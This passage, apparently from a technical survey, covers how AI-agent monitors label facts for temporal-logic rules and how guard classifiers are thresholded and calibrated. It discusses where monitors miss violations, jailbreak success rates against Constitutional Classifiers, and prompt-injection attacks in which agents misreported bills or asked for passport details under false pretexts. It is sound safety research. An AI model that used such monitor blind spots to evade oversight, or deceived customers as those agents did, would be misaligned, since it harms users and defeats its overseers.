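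Other facts come from the text of tool replies. A customer counts as identified if the lookup tool's reply differs from "Error: user not found". In a specification that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the same shop, the check for another tool uses "Error: User not found", with a capital U. Such a check treats a failed lookup as a success if the tool's real error message differs from the expected one by even a single letter.

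The customer's consent is probably the least reliable proposition. The researchers added a tool called action_confirmed, which only records the customer's approval in the trace, and the agent decides when to call it. If the agent misreads "let me think about it" as a yes, it records an approval and the solver accepts the cancellation that follows. The inspection rule reads the tool call correctly, but the agent has done the labelling, so its misunderstanding causes both the wrong label and the wrong action.

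### A proof that holds for any labels

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, go further in verifying the monitor. Their system also checks each tool call before it runs, against policies written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They prove that for every formula, history and interpretation of the atoms, the monitor returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula.

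An atom is an atomic proposition, and an interpretation determines which histories it is true for. The proof therefore covers any labeller, including one that marks *paid* at random. Unlike TRAC's theorem, the proof doesn't assume a perfect labeller, so it shows only that the decision is correct given the labels.

Sankar and colleagues say that their proof doesn't cover the adapter (the code that reads facts from the database), the translation of the English policy into Lean, or how a conversation becomes a record of consent. In their tests on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a separate language model simulated a confirmation screen from the dialogue. It sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the payment limit the user had set.

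Without a guard, agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 τ²-bench runs. With LEANGUARD they executed none, which the authors say its design guarantees. A language model that judged the runs against the English policy still objected to 6.5% of those with LEANGUARD, compared with 9.7% of those without a guard. These figures are rough because the judge makes mistakes. Of the 97 calls it objected to, 38 concerned consent that LEANGUARD had on record, and 22 concerned facts that LEANGUARD could look up but the judge couldn't see.

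LEANGUARD also treats missing data differently from MonPoly. Suppose a policy allows shipping if the order is *not* disputed, and the dispute field is empty. A monitor that treats missing facts as false would allow the shipment. LEANGUARD instead reports an error and blocks the call. This is safer but stops some legitimate work. In tests on DTap, a collection of prompt-injection attacks and harmless tasks, LEANGUARD blocked 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything under the same tool name.

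### Keyword rules on free text

Developers can also apply inspection rules to the messages themselves. A common example is a rule that marks *refused* if the agent's reply contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that". Suppose the shop's policy is that once the agent has refused a refund, it must not grant one later in the conversation:

□(refused → □¬refund)

The labeller wrongly marks "I'm sorry for the delay, your refund is on its way" as a refusal, and the refund then causes a false alarm. It misses "Refunds only go back to the original card", a refusal that contains none of the listed phrases, so the monitor also misses the violation if the customer keeps pushing and the agent gives in.

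Adding phrases to the list reduces missed cases but creates more false positives. Kekatos and colleagues faced this trade-off when they searched the users' messages in STAC for approvals. A loose keyword list found approvals in 70 of the 483 chains, and a strict one found them in 39. Neither count was checked against human reference labels, so the error rates are unknown. Only 3 chains had an approval before the harmful step, where it could have mattered.

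Keywords can be more reliable when a rule also checks where the message appears. In τ-bench, every approval that the researchers counted came directly after a message in which the agent made no tool call, which suggests that the user was answering a proposal. A rule can check this position without interpreting the text.

### Should monitors use only such rules?

One argument for using only inspection rules is that their decisions can be repeated. When Sankar and colleagues replayed their logs, they reproduced all 7,720 of LEANGUARD's decisions. Errors are also easy to trace. After finding the problem with "ack", the researchers could identify the string responsible, correct it and rerun the whole study. If a language model had misjudged the same calls, there would have been no single line to fix.

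The rules themselves take little compute, although the checking around them may take a lot. MonPoly processed up to about 800,000 events per second with less than 15 MB of memory. Agent-C's solver is much slower. Harmless tasks run with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, 494 under DynaGuard and 333 without a guard. Agent-C needed less graphics memory than DynaGuard, which runs a second language model.

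The main objection is that many obligations concern what a message means. The general policies flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge because most of those records involve leaked private information, false claims or dangerous advice. About 29% of STAC cases are also harmful because of their content. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that needed only a harmful reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without a guard and 30.2% with LEANGUARD. Across all of DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LEANGUARD, but it did not allow a call that changed anything in any of them. The agents misreported a bill, for example, or asked for passport details under a false pretext.

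Developers can move some of these obligations into the structured log. If the customer has to press a button that shows the exact item and price, code can read *approved* without interpreting a conversation. Where the shop controls the interface, this is better than using a cleverer labeller. It doesn't work for a rule such as "never misrepresent the refund policy", because the violation is in what the agent writes, which the labeller has to interpret.

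## Trained classifiers that turn scores into propositions

Trained classifiers can label propositions that depend on what a message means. To build one, a developer marks the proposition true or false for each message in a set of examples. Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores, which run from 0 to 1, are high for messages where the proposition is true and low for those where it is false.

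Many of these classifiers are language models fine-tuned to answer with one word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The score is the model's probability for "unsafe" divided by its combined probability for both words.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the shop trains a classifier for *paid* and tests it on eight conversations, each ending with a different message:

| Last message | Payment confirmed? | Score |
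|---|---|---|
| Payment service: "confirmed" | Yes | 0.98 |
| Colleague: "The money for the lamp is in" | Yes | 0.91 |
| Customer: "Sent it just now, here's my receipt" | No | 0.86 |
| Payment service: "settled" | Yes | 0.74 |
| Customer: "You confirmed my payment last month" | No | 0.62 |
| Colleague: "You can tick off the lamp order" | Yes | 0.45 |
| Payment service: "pending" | No | 0.30 |
| Customer: "How can I pay?" | No | 0.04 |

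A threshold cuts this list at one point, and everything above the cut counts as *paid*:

| Threshold | False positives | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold avoids both errors, because the customer's receipt scores higher than two of the real confirmations. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better classifier reduces both.

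Which exchange is worthwhile depends on the rule. In the shipping rule, *paid* discharges an obligation and a false *paid* does more damage than a missed one, so the shop wants a high threshold. Now suppose the shop also forbids the agent to ask for payment once the customer has paid:

□(paid → ¬ask)

Here *paid* helps to trigger the alarm, so a false positive raises an alarm on a legitimate payment reminder, and a false negative lets a second demand for money go undetected. If the shop worries more about missed violations than false alarms, the threshold for *paid* should be low. The same applies to a proposition that triggers an alarm on its own, such as "the reply contains another customer's address", although its false positives add up over a long conversation.

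The costs of the two errors determine the exact threshold. Let c_F be the cost of a false positive and c_M the cost of a missed case, and suppose that a score of p means the proposition is true with probability p. The expected cost of marking it true is (1 − p) × c_F, and the expected cost of marking it false is p × c_M. Marking it true is cheaper if

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If a false *paid* costs nine times as much as a missed one under the shipping rule, the threshold is 0.9. If a missed *paid* costs one and a half times as much as a false one under the payment reminder rule, the threshold is 0.4. The shop can apply both thresholds to the same score to get two propositions, a strict *paid* for shipping and a loose one for reminders.

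This calculation requires the scores to be accurate probabilities. A developer who doubts this can instead set a limit on false positives and choose the threshold that catches the most true cases within that limit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this for its own classifiers.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even if a user attempts a jailbreak. One classifier reads the user's input. Another scores the reply after each token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the reply off as soon as the score passes a threshold. This enforces a rule of the form "never p", so one false positive at any token stops the reply.

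The researchers generated most of the training data from a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content in plain English. The version for chemical weapons lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not harmless wrote requests of every kind, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers then varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and added harmless conversations from contractors.

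The harmless examples also help the classifiers catch harmful requests. Including those from the constitution in training improved robustness against jailbreaks by over 40%. Without them, harmless chemistry questions probably get high scores, so the threshold has to rise to keep false positives within the limit.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within three limits. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate in multi-turn conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points, and their false-positive rate on single messages could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, they could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points.

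Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present a successor that judges each reply together with the conversation before it. They measured its refusals on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The table shows how often each version refused or would have refused:

| Classifiers | Tested on | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, all four weapon types | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% |
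| All four weapon types, improved method | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons | 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat | 3.4 points more than without classifiers |
| Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | Production traffic | 0.073% |
| 2026 production system | Production traffic | 0.05% |

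The refusal rate on ordinary traffic is a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate, because very few ordinary users ask about such weapons. The 44% came from a prototype whose design and thresholds favoured catching attacks. The increase in refusals was about nine times as large on chemistry queries as on general traffic, so specificity can be high across all traffic but much lower on harmless queries that resemble harmful ones.

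Cunningham and colleagues compare their new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But when they rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new design explains only a small part of the drop.

To measure missed cases, Sharma and colleagues used 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the training data. Fewer than 5% succeeded against Claude with the classifiers, compared with 86% against Claude alone. Language models graded the replies, so the reference labels also contain errors.

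The 2026 paper counts serious vulnerabilities instead. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the production system and 13 in 695,000 on the older design. At the older rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance. These counts also don't give a rate of missed cases, because each vulnerability is a method that worked for several questions, not a single message.

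The production system screens all traffic with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The guarded model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards, with thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat. Attacks succeeded against the best probe in about 1.4% of cases. This nearly matched a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. In production, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar system in which a prompted language model decides cases that score between two thresholds. More complex classifiers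 on the same activations may add little. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a simple linear classifier let 3.31% of attacks through, while two more complex ones let through 2.84% and 3.01%. All three wrongly refused 15.56% of harmless prompts.

### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

A score is calibrated if nine out of ten cases with a score of 0.9 are true, seven out of ten with a score of 0.7, and so on. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this on 12 datasets for nine guard models, which are classifiers that check prompts or replies for harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard is one of them. Their measure, the expected calibration error, groups decisions by confidence, meaning the probability the model gives to the label it chose. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each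 group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a guard makes 800 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right. It makes another 200 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The first group is off by 15 percentage points and the second by none. Since the first group contains 0.8 of the decisions, the calibration error is 0.8 × 15, or 12 percentage points.

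The guards' average errors ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. Liu and colleagues note that anything above 10% usually counts as poor. The guards tended to be overconfident, and several made most of their decisions with more than 90% confidence. With an overconfident classifier, a threshold of 0.9 lets through more false *paid* labels than the cost calculation predicts. Newer guards are somewhat better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Reconstructed* an average error of 8.75% for their own model, LLaDA-Guard, and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

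The usual remedy for miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling, which converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts the result back. With T = 4, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76. The developer fits T on labelled examples. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) applied this method to six general-purpose language models that judged whether content was harmful. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

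Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, though, so a developer can get the same labels from the original scores by changing the threshold. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee few errors. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error in Hu's main ranking but missed 54% of the harmful content, more than any other model.

Calibration also depends on how common true cases are. Suppose half the cases in a test set are true, and 90% of the cases that a classifier scores at 0.9 are true. If only one case in ten is true in operation, and the classifier scores true and false cases as it did in the test, the odds that a case scored at 0.9 is true fall from 9:1 to 1:1, or 50%. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities, for example, are based on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

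The customary threshold of 0.5 can be far from the best one, even for a classifier that ranks messages well. In tests by Lek and colleagues, the guard ShieldGemma 2B scored 90.9 out of 100 on one set of replies by a measure that covers all thresholds. At 0.5, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are correct, was only 26.2. A different threshold would presumably have worked much better.

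Some classifiers give scores so close to zero or one that there is no useful threshold to choose. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before giving a verdict were at zero or one. When limited to 1% false positives, the guard kept about a tenth of its sensitivity. A guard trained to output only the label had smoother scores and a calibration error of 4.3%.

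### Errors on data unlike the training data

Developers choose a classifier's threshold using the data they have, and its error rates may differ on other data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) set thresholds that gave 1% false positives on familiar safe conversations. At its threshold, a guard model caught only 38.8% of unsafe conversations of unfamiliar kinds. Adding a detector for unusual inputs raised this to 44.8%, but the combination also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili because the detector responded to the language. With 20 Swahili conversations in the detector's training data, that share fell to 7.6%.

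Unfamiliar data can increase either kind of error. Hu tested four guards on the same items from six datasets. All four had lower false-positive rates than the general-purpose models, which averaged 32.9%. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 3 flagged about 5% of them, WildGuard flagged 23%, and the smaller of two Granite Guardian models flagged 72%.

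Classifiers may score too well on public benchmarks because similar prompts were in their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91% on public prompts to 34% on 145 newly written ones. The new set is small, and accuracy doesn't show which kind of error increased. But 34% is worse than guessing, so the guard probably misclassifies the new prompts for a systematic reason.

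How well a guard works also depends on the language. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developers' own guards with four public ones. On prompts in five widely spoken languages (French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese), Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 56.3 and Qwen3Guard-4B scored 88.3. The developers' larger guard came within a point of Qwen3Guard-4B but flagged less than half as many harmless items, so guards with similar F1 scores can have very different false-positive rates. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, warns that English results overstate how well guards work in languages with little training data.

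A labeller's reliability can depend on which model wrote the text. Liu and colleagues grouped one set of replies by which of ten language models wrote them, and found that WildGuard's calibration error ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's replies to 37.3% on Koala's. The shop should therefore retest its classifiers if it moves its sales agent to another model, even if the rules and customers stay the same.

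### Why "harmful" is a poor substitute for a narrow proposition

A shop could use an existing guard model's "unsafe" label for the proposition "the reply contains another customer's address". The label would be true for an insult that contains no address, and might well be false for a friendly reply that contains another customer's address. Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the guard ranks messages by a different property.

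Guard models define "harmful" differently. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a dataset whose list of harms is much broader. Hu left a dataset of everyday moral judgements out of the guard comparison because the guards weren't built to judge such actions.

Broad safety training can also make a narrow classifier worse. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from several versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the base version, which had no safety training, gave the best results. The version already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because it had learned a different boundary. For example, it might classify every discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas the constitution for chemical weapons covers only explosives connected with such weapons.

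A broad label can also mix up what the user asked with what the agent answered. Liu and colleagues replaced the agent's replies with a single space and had Llama Guard 3 classify the empty replies. It gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones. A monitor needs separate propositions for the request and the reply. Otherwise, a rule that the agent must never give dangerous instructions can produce a false alarm when a user asks for them and the agent refuses.

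The alternative is to train a classifier for the exact proposition. Labelled examples are often scarce, but *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a way to produce them for questions about legal communications. A program specifies each document's details, including its type, deadline and legal matter. Fixed rules derive the labels from this specification, and the system then generates a matching text. For the proposition *paid*, the specification could state the order number, the payment status and who reports it. The label would be true only if the payment service or an authorised colleague confirmed payment for the order in question.

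Such a dataset needs many near misses, like a customer's "sent it just now" or a confirmation for last month's order. In the training data of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available guard model, 47.9% of about 1.26 million records are harmless cases close to the boundary, 35.0% are harmful and 17.2% are ordinary harmless messages.

Generated examples cover only the situations that someone thought to specify, so a classifier for *paid* may fail on gift card payments if nobody specified them. Each new proposition also needs its own specification, training run and threshold, whereas a prompted language model needs only a new question.

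## Language models as labellers of agent logs

Alamdari and colleagues tested prompted language models as labellers of AI agent logs. A model labelled each step, and TRAC then applied the LTL rule to the labels by progression. They compared this with the more common LLM-as-a-judge method, in which one model reads the whole log and lists the rules the agent broke.

TRAC separates labelling from checking the formula because the two tasks need different abilities. A program needs some understanding of language to recognise that "LOAD package2 into area a1" puts a package into a truck, but it doesn't have to remember earlier steps. It needs memory to check that no other package enters that area in the next 300 steps, and this check involves no language. Language models are good at recognising patterns but, as Ferrando notes, they make mistakes and give no formal guarantees. Progression always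 applies the formula correctly but can't interpret text. In the lamp conversation, the labeller would decide whether *ship* and *paid* hold at each of the five steps, without ever seeing the shipping rule.

### Three simulated environments

The tests used three simulated environments, in which the agent acts by issuing short text commands.

- IPC-Trucks is a delivery task from the fifth International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. The agent has one truck and 20 packages, and can load, unload, drive and deliver. The truck has four loading areas, one behind another. There are 27 rules, for example that package 2 must be delivered before package 1, that package 1 may be loaded at most once, and that a package may only go into an area if all areas nearer the door are free.
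- TextWorld is a text adventure game in which the agent cooks a meal. It has four rules, such as never dropping anything and never leaving the kitchen.
- ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and the agent's task is to use a thermometer. One of its five rules is to measure a substance's temperature before putting the substance into a box.

The IPC-Trucks rules came with the competition task, and a program translated them into LTL. The researchers wrote the rules for the other two environments and translated them by hand. One TextWorld rule allows the agent to take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. In LTL, this can be written as

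□(knife → ○(cut ∨ ○(cut ∨ ○(cut ∨ ○cut))))

Each ○ moves the check one step forward. If the agent takes the knife and then does something else for the next four steps, progression reduces the formula to False at the fourth.

Several language models acted as agents and produced the logs. Their prompts included the rules and an instruction to comply, but the agents still broke some of the rules. Another model was then given a text and a list of propositions, and had to decide whether the action satisfied each one. If a proposition named an object, the model had to check whether the action used it, and if it named an action, whether the agent was performing it. Some propositions came with examples.

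For the reference labels, the researchers wrote code that read the true propositions from the simulator's state at each step. TRAC_R, the variant that resets after each final verdict, turned these labels into reference verdicts. The researchers scored each method against the reference verdicts over 40 runs, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of reported cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the method reports. If a log contains 16 violations and an auditor reports 10, of which 8 are real, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. The F1 scores in these tests count correctly reported satisfactions along with violations, so they don't measure the share of violations each method caught.

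### Why larger models didn't label IPC-Trucks better

The table shows the share of labels that each model got right. The 95% confidence intervals are at most one percentage point either side.

| Labeller | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
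| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In TextWorld, the smallest model was clearly worse than the others. In IPC-Trucks, all six models scored between 0.77 and 0.79, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than Llama 3.3 70B. Alamdari and colleagues don't explain this, but their prompt suggests that the labeller may have lacked the information it needed.

Suppose the log contains these two actions:

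1. LOAD package2 into area a1
2. LOAD package5 into area a2

The second action breaks a rule because package 2 is in area a1, which is nearer the door. The text of the action doesn't mention a1, so to label "a1 is free" correctly, the model would have to keep track of every loading and unloading since the start. It would also have to keep track of the truck's location and whether the agent has already unloaded a package that it is about to deliver. TRAC defines a labelling function as taking the whole history as input. However, the labelling prompt covers a single action and has no separate place for the history or the truck's contents, and even a larger model can't recover facts that are missing from its input.

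In the other two environments, the rules mostly concern actions that the log names directly, such as taking, dropping, opening or looking around. Where a rule depends on the past, as with the thermometer, the formula keeps track of earlier events, so the language model doesn't have to. This would explain why accuracy is so much higher in these environments.

The prompt and the reference code may also have treated lasting facts differently. "Package 2 has been delivered" stays true after the delivery, but the model is prompted to check what the current action does. If, for illustration, 22% of all labels were for true facts that the action didn't mention, every model that answered "no" to them would score 78%, however capable it was. A direct test would be to calculate accuracy for each proposition, then show the labeller the full history and see whether the scores for "a1 is free" improve.

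If the hypothesis is right, a developer could show the labeller the whole history, but this is expensive. In a log of 100 steps, the labeller would read 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on, which adds up to 5,050 steps of text. It would also have to keep track of the truck's contents itself. A better solution is to label only events and let the formula keep track. Let *in* mean that a package goes into area a1 at this step, and *out* that one comes out. The rule that a1 must be free before loading then becomes

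□(in → ○((¬in U out) ∨ □¬in))

After a package goes in, no other may go in until one has come out. The part after the ○ has the same form as the shipping rule. If each action in the log names the loading area, a model can label both propositions from one line of text, and progression then checks the rule without error.

### How 98% accuracy can hide missed cases

Accuracy is a misleading score if most propositions are false at most steps. Suppose a log has 1,000 steps and 20 propositions, exactly one of which is true at each step. That makes 20,000 labels, of which 1,000 should be "true". Three labellers could score as follows:

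| Labeller | True cases marked true | False cases marked true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "none" | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 19,000 | 95% |
| Cautious | 600 of 1,000 | 0 of 19,000 | 98% |
| Eager | 1,000 of 1,000 | 400 of 19,000 | 98% |

The labeller that always answers "none" detects nothing and still scores 95%. The general formula, with q for the share of cases that are true, is

accuracy = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × specificity

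With q = 0.05, specificity determines almost the whole score. An accuracy of 98% is then compatible with any sensitivity from 60% to 100%.

Under the shipping rule, the cautious labeller would miss many violations because it overlooks 40% of dispatches. The eager labeller detects every dispatch, but it wrongly marks *paid* at 2.1% of the steps before payment. If these errors are independent, it will have wrongly discharged the rule by step 50 in about 65% of runs.

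Alamdari and colleagues' accuracy figures alone don't support their conclusion that language models are highly effective labellers, because they report neither sensitivity nor specificity, nor how often the propositions were true. If half the cases in ScienceWorld were true, an accuracy of 98% would mean a sensitivity of at least 96%. If one in twenty were true, the same accuracy would be only three points better than answering "none" every time. At that rate in IPC-Trucks, answering "none" every time would beat all six models by at least 16 points, although propositions such as "a1 is free" are probably true more often than that.

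### Labeller plus logic against a single judge

The verdicts are stronger evidence for TRAC than the label accuracies. The researchers compared it with three versions of the judge:

- a judge with only the log and the rules in English
- a judge that also saw one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule
- a judge that also received the correct labels at every step, with instructions to treat them as true

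TRAC_R with a language model as labeller had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. Even with small models as labellers, it did better than the largest models used as judges. This can make audits cheaper, since small models cost much less to use than a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro.

TRAC_R also came first in IPC-Trucks, where more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. Many of those errors presumably made no difference. For example, the labeller might wrongly mark area a3 as occupied while the truck is driving, when no rule depends on that label.

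Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably improve their scores. Alamdari and colleagues infer that the judges struggle mainly with reasoning about the order of facts, rather than with recognising individual facts. This is plausible, but the labels also made the prompt longer by putting a list of true statements next to every action, most of them irrelevant to any given rule. The extra text may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

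In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) also argue for checking agents' logs against temporal rules, objecting that final-answer scores and language-model judges don't capture how an agent arrived at its answer. That objection applies to judges that see only the answer. The judges in the TRAC experiments saw every action and still did worse, which is a more serious problem for using language models as judges.

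### Distance, number of rules and number of propositions

To find out why the judges failed, the researchers generated artificial logs that are trivial to label, with lines such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The attributes are random, so a model can't guess what comes next from experience, as it could guess that an invoice will be paid. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They tested each setting on 40 samples across 10 random seeds.

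The simple rule was

◇(A ∧ ○◇B)

This means that A must occur and B must occur at a later step. The complex rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events, all ending in the same event.

In one experiment, the distance between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models' accuracy started to drop at a distance of about 10 steps and fell almost to chance, while frontier models (the most capable at the time) stayed accurate. On the complex rule, frontier models declined much as the smaller models had on the simple rule, and the smaller models performed at chance.

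Progression avoids this problem because once A has occurred, the simple rule shrinks to ◇B and stays in that form until B occurs, however many steps that takes. The researchers didn't run TRAC on these logs because TRAC makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

They also varied the number of rules the model had to check at once, from 1 to 20, and the number of objects described at each step. More objects mean more propositions, most of which are irrelevant to the rule. Both changes had much the same effect as distance. Smaller models got worse even on simple rules, and frontier models got worse on complex ones.

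These experiments don't fully isolate each cause. The logs got longer as the distance grew, so the decline could be due to length as well as distance. In the test with several complex rules, the average gap between events also rose from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five, then fell to 40 with twenty. Longer gaps therefore can't explain a decline between five and twenty rules.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* gives a simple model of why long tasks are hard. It tests language models on tasks such as tracking positions on a grid, and approximates the chance of a correct answer after N steps as

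P(correct) = p^N

Here p is the chance of getting one step right, assuming errors are independent. For frontier models, p was above 0.92 on two of the three kinds of task. At 0.92, the chance of a correct answer would be 43% after 10 steps and under 2% after 50. A labeller's errors also add up over a long log, but a labeller that reads one action at a time doesn't carry a mistake from one step into the next.

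Rewriting the rule didn't reliably help the judges either. The researchers tried seven kinds of rule, each in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula, and no format was consistently better across models and rules. Wording can still matter, though. In *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, Marín (2025) tested eight models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters on whether a deadline had passed, and changes of format alone moved accuracy by 30 to 60 percentage points. The models that failed treated every closed time window as still open. These results may not apply to larger models.

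### The case for a single judge

A judge needs only the log and the rule in plain English, whereas TRAC needs someone to choose the propositions, write the formula and check that it means the same as the rule. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to identify all the relevant propositions and to turn a vague description into LTL. A judge can also catch problems that nobody anticipated. If the sales agent tells a customer to send the money to a private account, a monitor whose only propositions are *ship* and *paid* has no label for this, but a judge that reads the conversation may flag it.

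The test setup also made the judges' task difficult. In IPC-Trucks, a judge had to check all 27 rules for every action in a single answer, whereas progression can handle each rule separately. Since accuracy fell as the number of rules increased, a judge that checked one rule at a time would probably have done better, though it would have needed 27 calls. For the artificial logs, the models were simply prompted to answer "VALID" or "INVALID" and had no tools. A judge that can write and run code could extract the events from the log and check their order with a short program, much as TRAC does. The researchers suggest, as future work, using language models to write monitors as code.

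Another reason for caution is that the reference verdicts come from TRAC_R, which uses the same formulas and resets as the tested version of TRAC, so the two can differ only in their labels. A judge reads the English rules, and if a formula doesn't quite match the English, the judge loses points for following the English. For example, TRAC_R doesn't count a third loading of package 1 as a violation, because it resets after the second. The judge is instructed to treat every action as done even if it broke a rule, so it should report both the second and the third loading, and its report on the third would count as a false alarm.

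Timing can have a similar effect. If an agent takes the knife and never uses it, the reference marks the violation four steps after the agent took it. The English rule includes an instruction to report the violation then and not earlier. A judge that reported it when the agent took the knife would have identified the right problem at the wrong step. If the scoring matches reports step by step, that report would count as both a false alarm and a missed violation.

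It isn't clear how much of TRAC's lead comes from these differences. People could find out by labelling violations in a sample of the logs, using only the English rules. The shared formulas can't explain the results on the artificial logs, though, because TRAC wasn't part of that test and the judges still got worse as the logs became more complicated.

The exact scores are also out of date. An earlier version of the work, by Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, in *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, dates from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the table. Current models would probably do better as judges, at least on short logs and simple rules, but they might not do better as labellers in IPC-Trucks if the prompt still leaves out the truck's state.

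The environments also make labelling easier, because the commands are short and come from a small set. In all three cases ordinary code can produce perfect labels, so a developer with such logs would have little reason to use a language model. An accuracy of 98% on commands like "take knife" is weak evidence of how well the same model would recognise a payment confirmation in a conversation.

### Using the labels to prevent violations

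TRAC can also try to stop an agent before it breaks a rule. In this version, called TRAC_{P+I}, the monitor generates several possible continuations of the run at each step. It labels each continuation, applies progression, and takes the share that ends in a violation as the estimated risk. In the experiments, it looked three steps ahead. If the risk reached a threshold, the monitor intervened in one of three ways:

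- It generated five possible actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It added the part of the rule that the agent still had to satisfy to the prompt, in English, and told the agent to double-check.
- It replaced the agent's action with one from a copy of the same model that had instructions to follow the rules but no task to complete.

The researchers tested this over 40 runs in each environment, using smaller IPC-Trucks tasks than in the audit, and counted violations with rule-based labels. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced the violation rate, and the agents completed about as much of their tasks as before. A developer can't tell from this result which intervention to choose in advance, and the best of three will often look better than no intervention partly by chance.

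Sampling makes the risk estimate fairly robust to occasional labelling errors. Suppose a proposition must never hold and the labeller has a false-positive rate of 1% per step. The labeller would then flag about 3% of harmless three-step continuations as violations. If the monitor generates ten continuations and intervenes when at least three are flagged, independent errors would cause a needless intervention at only about 0.3% of steps. But if the labeller always misreads a certain command, and the agent is likely to use that command next, most continuations will contain the same error.

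## Language models as labellers of conversations

TRAC's labellers read short commands from a small set, whereas people in a conversation hint, change the subject and take things back. Li and colleagues built SpecGuard for conversations. It labels each turn (one user message and its reply) and raises an alarm when the labels match one of ten temporal formulas that describe violations. It assigns labels using hand-written text patterns rather than a language model, but the same decisions arise with any labeller of conversations. Two other systems, Grounded Continuation and RvLLM, use language models to label.

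### Fifteen propositions

SpecGuard's propositions fall into three groups:

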